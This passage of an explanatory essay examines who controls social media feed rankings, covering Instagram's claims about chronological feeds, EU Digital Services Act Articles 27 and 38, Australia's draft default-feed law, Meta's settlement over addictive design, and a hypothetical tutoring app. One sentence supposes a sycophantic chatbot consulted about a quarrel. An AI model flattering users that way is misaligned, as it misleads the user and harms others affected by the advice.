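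The company also decides which rankings users can choose from, so having a choice gives them less control than it seems to when the options are poor. If the company offers only its usual ranking and a chronological feed, a user can't ask for posts that she will still be glad to have read next week. Some of the alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation, while earlier experiments with chronological feeds found no such effect.

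#### Instagram's warning

In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued that people who opt out of its ranking get a worse service. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply, according to an ABC account of a press briefing cited in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026). He added that posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed.

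Mosseri was speaking while Australia consulted on a law that would make platforms offer users a choice, and Instagram's owner, Meta, makes money from the time people spend on the app. His figure is also a maximum, not an average. It may still be correct, and Meta has better data on the question than almost anyone else. But a fall in engagement doesn't show that users are worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' crisps model, with the same invented values as before, removing all temptation from the more tempting feed shortens a session from 14 items to 10 and raises the user's benefit from 1 to 5. Constantin makes a similar point about the Australian bill, which exists because legislators regard engagement and time on the platform as the harm.

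The fall in satisfaction is better evidence for Mosseri's case, because it is based on what users say about their experience. But if Instagram assigned people to the chronological feed at random, the average would include many who would never have chosen it, and those who wanted it might have been happier than before. The complaint about brands is plausible too, since a chronological feed favours whoever posts most. Constantin replies that Instagram's ranking led professional accounts to post so often. Even if so, a user who switches to the chronological feed now will still see their posts.

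#### Choices that affect other people

Individual choice works best when the chooser bears the consequences. If someone chooses a sycophantic chatbot and asks it about a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel has no control over that choice. Similarly, people who choose a feed full of insults against their political opponents may treat those opponents worse.

On the tutoring app, learners' separate choices can add up to a policy for teachers. Suppose each learner may choose between the teacher with the best results and a fair distribution of lessons. One learner's choice hardly affects the distribution, so even a learner who cares about fairness may pick the best teacher for herself. If all learners do this, the app ends up with something like Q, and most teachers lose their work although nobody decided that they should. The popular teachers would also soon be fully booked, so many learners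 would not get the teacher they chose.

### What the law requires

A legal duty binds a company even when it conflicts with the company's interests, and it can protect people who have no account and no seat on a panel. So far, legislators have mostly used such duties to regulate disclosure, choice and dangerous features, leaving companies free to choose what their systems maximise.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, except most small businesses. A platform that uses a recommender system must explain the system's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions. This includes the most significant criteria for suggesting items and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways to rank content, it must let users switch between them at any time, in the part of the service where the ranking appears.

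Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

Article 27 should let a user learn that comments count heavily in her feed, but it gives her no right to make them count less. Article 38 gives her an alternative feed that doesn't use profiling, but that feed can still rank posts by engagement. For example, a platform could show everyone in a country the posts that attracted the most comments that day, which would require no profile of her but could still reward angry arguments.

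#### Australia's draft law

The Australian government wants to put the choice in front of users instead of leaving it in a settings menu. It announced a "duty of care" for online platforms in November 2024 (Associated Press, *Australia will require social media platforms to act to prevent online harm*, 2024) and released draft legislation on 8 September 2026. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) says the government is consulting on the draft and will introduce legislation to Parliament in 2026.

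Under the draft, social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, either one that includes personalised recommendations or one that shows posts from the friends and creators they follow. In its description, the government doesn't say that the second feed must be chronological, so Mosseri's figures may not apply if platforms are allowed to put those posts in a more useful order.

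The draft would also require digital services, including games and chatbots, to protect people under 18 from addictive features and several kinds of harmful content. Companies would have to document how they address the risks they identify and make sure their measures keep working. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, could seek penalties of up to A$109.2 million (about US$79 million).

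A prompt should reach many people who would never open a settings menu. But most experts who spoke to The Straits Times would have preferred platforms to leave out algorithmic content unless users asked for it, though they thought this would be more divisive and provoke a fierce backlash from the companies. The disagreement is about who should benefit when users do nothing. If people who ignore the prompt keep the ranked feed, the company benefits.

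#### Addictive design

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states about its social media services. According to Bloomberg's *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (2026), the company must also limit how long young people can scroll and stop them from switching off certain safety settings without a parent's consent. The EU has been investigating claims that Meta's products are addictive to children.

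The settlement limits what Meta can do with its metric. If a system may not keep a teenager scrolling beyond a certain point, Meta can't increase that teenager's minutes of use past that point, however much weight the company gives to engagement. In effect, the states have obtained a minimum standard for young users. Because the settlement is an agreement rather than a verdict, it doesn't establish that designing a feed for engagement is unlawful.

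Such limits use time as an imperfect proxy for harm, since an hour spent talking to friends may do a teenager good while ten minutes of bullying does harm. They also give companies a reason to make each permitted minute more absorbing or fill it with more advertisements. Regulators would need to monitor what happens to young people as well as whether the app closes on time.

Law also shifts power to institutions that ordinary users may have little influence over. Legislators can misunderstand a technology or listen mainly to well-funded companies, and a government that could dictate how feeds rank political posts might favour its own side. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to anticipate this worry when he said his proposal was "not about giving government control". Rules about disclosure and choice carry less of this risk than a rule specifying what platforms must maximise,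 but they leave more of the decision to the company.

For the tutoring app, a ban on features that keep children on the screen late into the evening could rule out P, or force the company to change it so much that it brought in fewer minutes. The ban would not help anyone choose between Q and R, which both aim at mastery and differ mainly in who gets the work. Employment law could affect that choice indirectly. If teachers had a right to notice and some pay when their lessons stopped, their fallback would be better and Q would cost the company more. But learners, teachers and the company would still disagree about how long a learner should wait so that another teacher can earn a living.
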